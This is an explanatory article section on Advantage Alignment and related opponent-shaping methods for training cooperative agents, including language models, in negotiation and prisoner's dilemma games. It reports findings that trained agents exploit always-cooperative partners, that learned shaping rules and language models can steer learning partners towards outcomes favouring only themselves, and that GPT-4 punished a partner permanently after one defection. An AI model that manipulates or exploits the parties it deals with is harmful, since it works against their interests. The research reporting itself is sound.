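### Advantage Alignment term by term

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced this approach to a small change in the usual training update in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. An advantage is the amount by which a move turned out better or worse than the player could have expected. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage from it is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage with

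*A*ₜ + *βγP*ₜ(*γA*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …).

The parts work as follows:

- *A*ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, as in ordinary training.
- *P*ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round.
- The bracket adds up the agent's past advantages. The discount *γ*, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.
- *β* sets the strength of the whole addition. At zero, only ordinary training remains.

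The sign of the bracket decides whether the addition favours the partner's interests or opposes them.

| Agent's past results | Moves that help the partner | Moves that hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose each player expected 30 coins from this round, the partner demands 60 and the agent demands 40. Measured in tens of coins, the agent's advantage is 1 and the partner's is 3. Ordinary training would make the demand of 40 more likely, whatever had happened before. Now suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9, and there was one earlier round in which the agent also expected 30 coins. If the agent got 50 in that round, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 5.9, so training encourages the concession more strongly. If the earlier talks failed, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 3 × 2.7, or about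 −6.3, so training discourages it.

The derivation assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own payoff and chooses moves with higher payoffs more often. The program needs the partner's rewards to calculate *P*ₜ, but only during training. The finished agent has the same information as any other player.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero when the players are already in equilibrium. This keeps good agreements stable, but the method also does nothing to move two agents away from a 60/40 convention once they have settled on it.

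### Results in the splitting games

In the prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained by Duque and colleagues learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a splitting game with public values, they were greedy at first, then gradually left each other the items the other valued more.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applied the method to a small Qwen model, with eight training runs per game and ten rounds in each game. The paper's two splitting games only scale down excessive claims, so the agent needs another way to discourage greed. The table gives average points per round.

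| Partner | Trust-and-Split: agent | Trust-and-Split: partner | Split No-Comm: agent | Split No-Comm: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 | 134.0 | 102.7 |

Two greedy agents earn 27.5 each in Trust-and-Split and 82.5 each in Split No-Comm. The Advantage Alignment agents earned much more than that with copies of themselves and lost little to greedy partners. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperative partner earned about seven points more against them than a greedy partner did. Against agents trained on summed rewards, a greedy partner earned slightly more than a cooperative one.

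In one sample game, the agent responded to the partner's excessive claim with a greedy claim of its own, then resumed cooperating two rounds later, after the partner had. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game.

The researchers also trained new learners to earn as much as they could in Trust-and-Split against a partner that no longer changed. The learners ended up cooperating with the Advantage Alignment agents. Those trained against GPT-OSS-120B, set to a low level of reasoning, began to profit from exploiting it after about 50 training steps. A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did the same after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran this test only once. This exploitability test is stronger evidence than a match against a fixed greedy script.

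The results are weaker evidence about compatibility. The researchers always paired learned agents by seed, so each Advantage Alignment agent met only its own copy and never one from another run. The score of 41.6 is therefore a self-play score, and agents that two developers trained separately with the method might score lower against each other.

The agents also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. In Split No-Comm, this earned them 134.0 points, more than the roughly 128 that full cooperation would have given each side. In Trust-and-Split, where two cooperative agents earn 49.9 points each, the Advantage Alignment agent claimed too much, which lowered its own score by 5 points and its partner's by almost 13.

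### What each part of the training contributed

Besides the alignment term, the training had two new parts. In half the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself drawn from a buffer. The researchers also compared each game with others that had the same random events, such as the same hands in Trust-and-Split, to reduce the effect of luck on the advantages. They removed one part at a time, with three runs for each version.

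| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison with matching games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Removing the buffer made the agents greedy in Split No-Comm but made little difference in the other two games. The buffer was not enough by itself, since the agents became greedy in every run without the alignment term. The comparison with matching games mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where the hands are random and private.

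The strength of the alignment term, *β*, also has to be chosen carefully. The agents become greedy if it is too low, but if it is too high they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. The researchers used 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Even with the full method, two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended with greedy agents. If those two pairs earned the usual 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 describes neither group well. A developer would have to test each finished agent before releasing it. The method also failed on another model family, Olmo 3, where all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, though the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

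The original result with small networks has also been hard to reproduce. The code for its prisoner's dilemma experiment was not public, so Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, and none of their six runs showed the published behaviour. The language-model study did get cooperation in that game, so the failure may come from details of the set-up.

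### Follow-ups from 2026

Researchers have not fully settled why Advantage Alignment finds cooperation in the first place. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that an improving agent tends to do better than its outdated estimates predict. Its past advantages are therefore positive on average, so the alignment term acts like a reward for joint welfare. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. The explanation can't account for the language-model results, because comparing each game with its matching games makes the advantages average zero from the start.

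The same paper uses a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high with up to ten companies and ten investors, while agents trained on summed rewards did so only with up to two of each.

Other work tries to avoid using the partner's rewards. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents that could remember the current game. Each agent played half of its prisoner's dilemma games against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random. It had to infer from its partner's moves which kind of partner it was facing.

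Weis and colleagues traced how the agents learned to cooperate. An agent trained with varied partners learns to adapt during a game. A second agent can learn to exploit this by rewarding the first just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two such exploiters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. If the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the simple random strategies, both sides ended up defecting. This may explain why the buffer in the language-model study was not enough, because it held only earlier versions of the agent, which probably offered less variety than those strategies. The method has so far worked only in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players want the same kind of agreement.

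*In Trust We Survive* (2026) also relies on each agent's own rewards. Its agents' trust rises and falls with their results, and they returned to cooperating after the researchers forced them to be greedy for long periods. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) pursues the same aim by having agents learn separate cooperative and adversarial strategies.

Shaping how a partner learns does not necessarily make the result fair. Lee and colleagues had a program discover its own learning rule by maximising an agent's total score over many matches. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in each match. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with such rules averaged 2.93 points each, close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation, even when their rules came from different training runs. But when an ordinary learner faced such an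 agent, the learner ended up cooperating in 93 percent of rounds and the agent in 16 percent. The agent averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.90. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) likewise reports that language models can steer a learning partner towards mutual benefit or towards outcomes that favour only themselves.

Of the games Lee and colleagues tested, Chicken is the closest to the demand game. If both players swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, both get nothing. When the new agents met two older kinds of shaping agent that insisted on going straight, the new agents mostly refused to swerve. They averaged about 0.1 points and their opponents about 0.3, although swerving every time would have given them 1. The new agents had learned their rule in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent loses much less by refusing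 a greedy partner. A developer should therefore train a conditional agent on the game it will actually play.

### Punishing by mistake

An agent that punishes greed will sometimes punish a partner that merely made a mistake, misread an offer or followed a different fairness rule. Advantage Alignment doesn't distinguish these cases from greed in training, because past advantages measure how well the agent did but not the reason for the result.

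In the demand game, one mistake can block all later deals. Suppose two agents both start at 50 and then copy each other's last demand. If one demands 60 by accident, the talks fail. In the next round it demands 50 and its partner demands 60, so the talks fail again. They keep swapping these demands and failing to agree unless a second mistake breaks the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above, the same mistake would leave two tit-for-tat players alternating between 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

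Permanent punishment is worse still. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes that when players make occasional errors, a player that never forgives inevitably ends up defecting for good. Language models can behave this way without being trained to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once, even if the partner went back to cooperating.

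One remedy is to limit the punishment. The Forgiver strategy retaliates once and then offers to cooperate again. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) lets the designer set the severity anywhere between ignoring a deviation and never forgiving it. In its simulations, players with limited retaliation returned to cooperation after an accident, while unforgiving ones retaliated until the deadline.

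Tolerance can also encourage greed. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row. In the 100-coin game, an agent might likewise demand 40 until its partner has asked for 60 twice in a row. A partner that alternates between 60 and 50 would never trigger the punishment and would average 55 coins. Forgiving at random is harder to exploit. The same limit applies as for accepting unfair demands at random, so greed is unprofitable if the agent responds to fewer than five in six greedy rounds by demanding 40, and to the rest by demanding 50.

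The agent can also treat its own mistakes differently from its partner's. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a player that normally follows tit-for-tat but, after its own error, does the opposite of what its partner did last, so it cooperates when the partner retaliates. If the partner defects twice in a row while the player cooperates, the player returns to tit-for-tat, which prevents the partner from repeatedly exploiting its cooperation. The player must notice its own error to apply this rule, which is easier when it mistyped a demand than when it misjudged one.

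When agents can talk, one that makes a move by mistake can explain it. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies this with language models that can't tell from a move alone whether it was deliberate. Sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's payoff or commit it to anything, so a greedy partner can send the same apology as an honest one. An agent therefore still has to limit how often it concedes after an apology.
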